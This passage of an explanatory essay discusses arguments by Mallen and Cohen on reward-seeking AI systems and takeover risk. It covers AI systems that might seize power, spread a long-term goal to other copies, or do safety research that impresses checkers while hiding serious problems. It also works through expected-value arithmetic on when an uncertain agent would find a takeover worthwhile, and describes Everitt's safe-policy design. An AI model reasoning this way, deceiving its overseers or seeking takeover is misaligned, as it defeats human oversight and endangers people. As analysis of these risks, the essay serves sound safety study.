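Such deals depend on trust, and Mallen expects systems that learn during use to discover whether their developers have lied to them about rewards. Developers would also have to give up more to satisfy some systems. For example, a system that wants to do the most important work its developers have would gain influence if they granted its wish.

Mallen still expects danger if reward-seekers become capable enough. He shares some of the scepticism that wanting reward for one episode would directly motivate a system to take over the world. But force could eventually be more reliable than trusting unpredictable humans, even for getting something humans could easily provide. A system that cared about the longer term would also have to trust humans to keep their promises after building far more powerful AI. The most patient agent in the table faces this problem, because generous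 rewards matter little to it unless its position is secure.

His other reasons for concern don't require the reward-seeker itself to want much power. If developers can secure a system's cooperation with few resources, so can their enemies. If an ambitious AI system promised others a reward after a takeover, the promise would be credible because keeping it would take so little of what the system had gained.

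A system's motives may also change while it is in use. One copy might develop a long-term goal during an ambitious task and then spread it to other copies through shared memory or messages. Mallen points out that this might need to happen only once. He also worries about systems that do safety research well enough to impress whoever checks it but leave serious problems hidden. This could give their developers false confidence as they build more dangerous AI.

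In these cases, catastrophe may come from a system pursuing a goal other than reward. Mallen doubts that AI systems capable of taking over will still be fitness-seekers, partly because competition and reflection may favour more ambitious goals. If he is right, reward-seeking could lead to a takeover mainly by producing or assisting the kind of agent described in the generic power-seeking argument.

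### An agent that no longer sees its reward

Stopping the agent's rewards would not necessarily make it less ambitious. If it can no longer test whether its reward follows the camera or the magic box, it should try to satisfy both hypotheses. In his essay, Cohen expects it to spend "vast resources" on each.

The agent's uncertainty does limit which kinds of takeover it would find worthwhile. Suppose it gives the camera hypothesis a probability of q, and its alternative to takeover is to continue the service, which is worth 818 with both the camera and the box at 0.9. A takeover that kept the camera at 1 but ruined the world, leaving the box at 0, would be worth 1,000 × q if it succeeded, so even with certain success it would be worthwhile only if q were above about 82%. A takeover that kept both numbers at 1 would be worth 1,000.

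An ordinary measure of success would restrain the agent less than the magic box does. If developers rewarded it for economic output, for example, it could try to earn high reward under both hypotheses by protecting the sensor that reported the figure and running an enormous automated economy that didn't need people.

Cohen thinks a design by Tom Everitt would leave an agent with the same kind of permanent uncertainty. This agent sees its rewards but uses them only to infer what rewards it would have received by following a fixed policy that its designers know to be safe. It then judges every plan by what it would have learned from those hypothetical rewards. Following the safe policy presumably never involves covering the camera, so the agent never learns which hypothesis is right. Cohen thinks this design could prevent catastrophe, but nobody has made it practical, and the agent would be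 less able to learn more about what its designers want.
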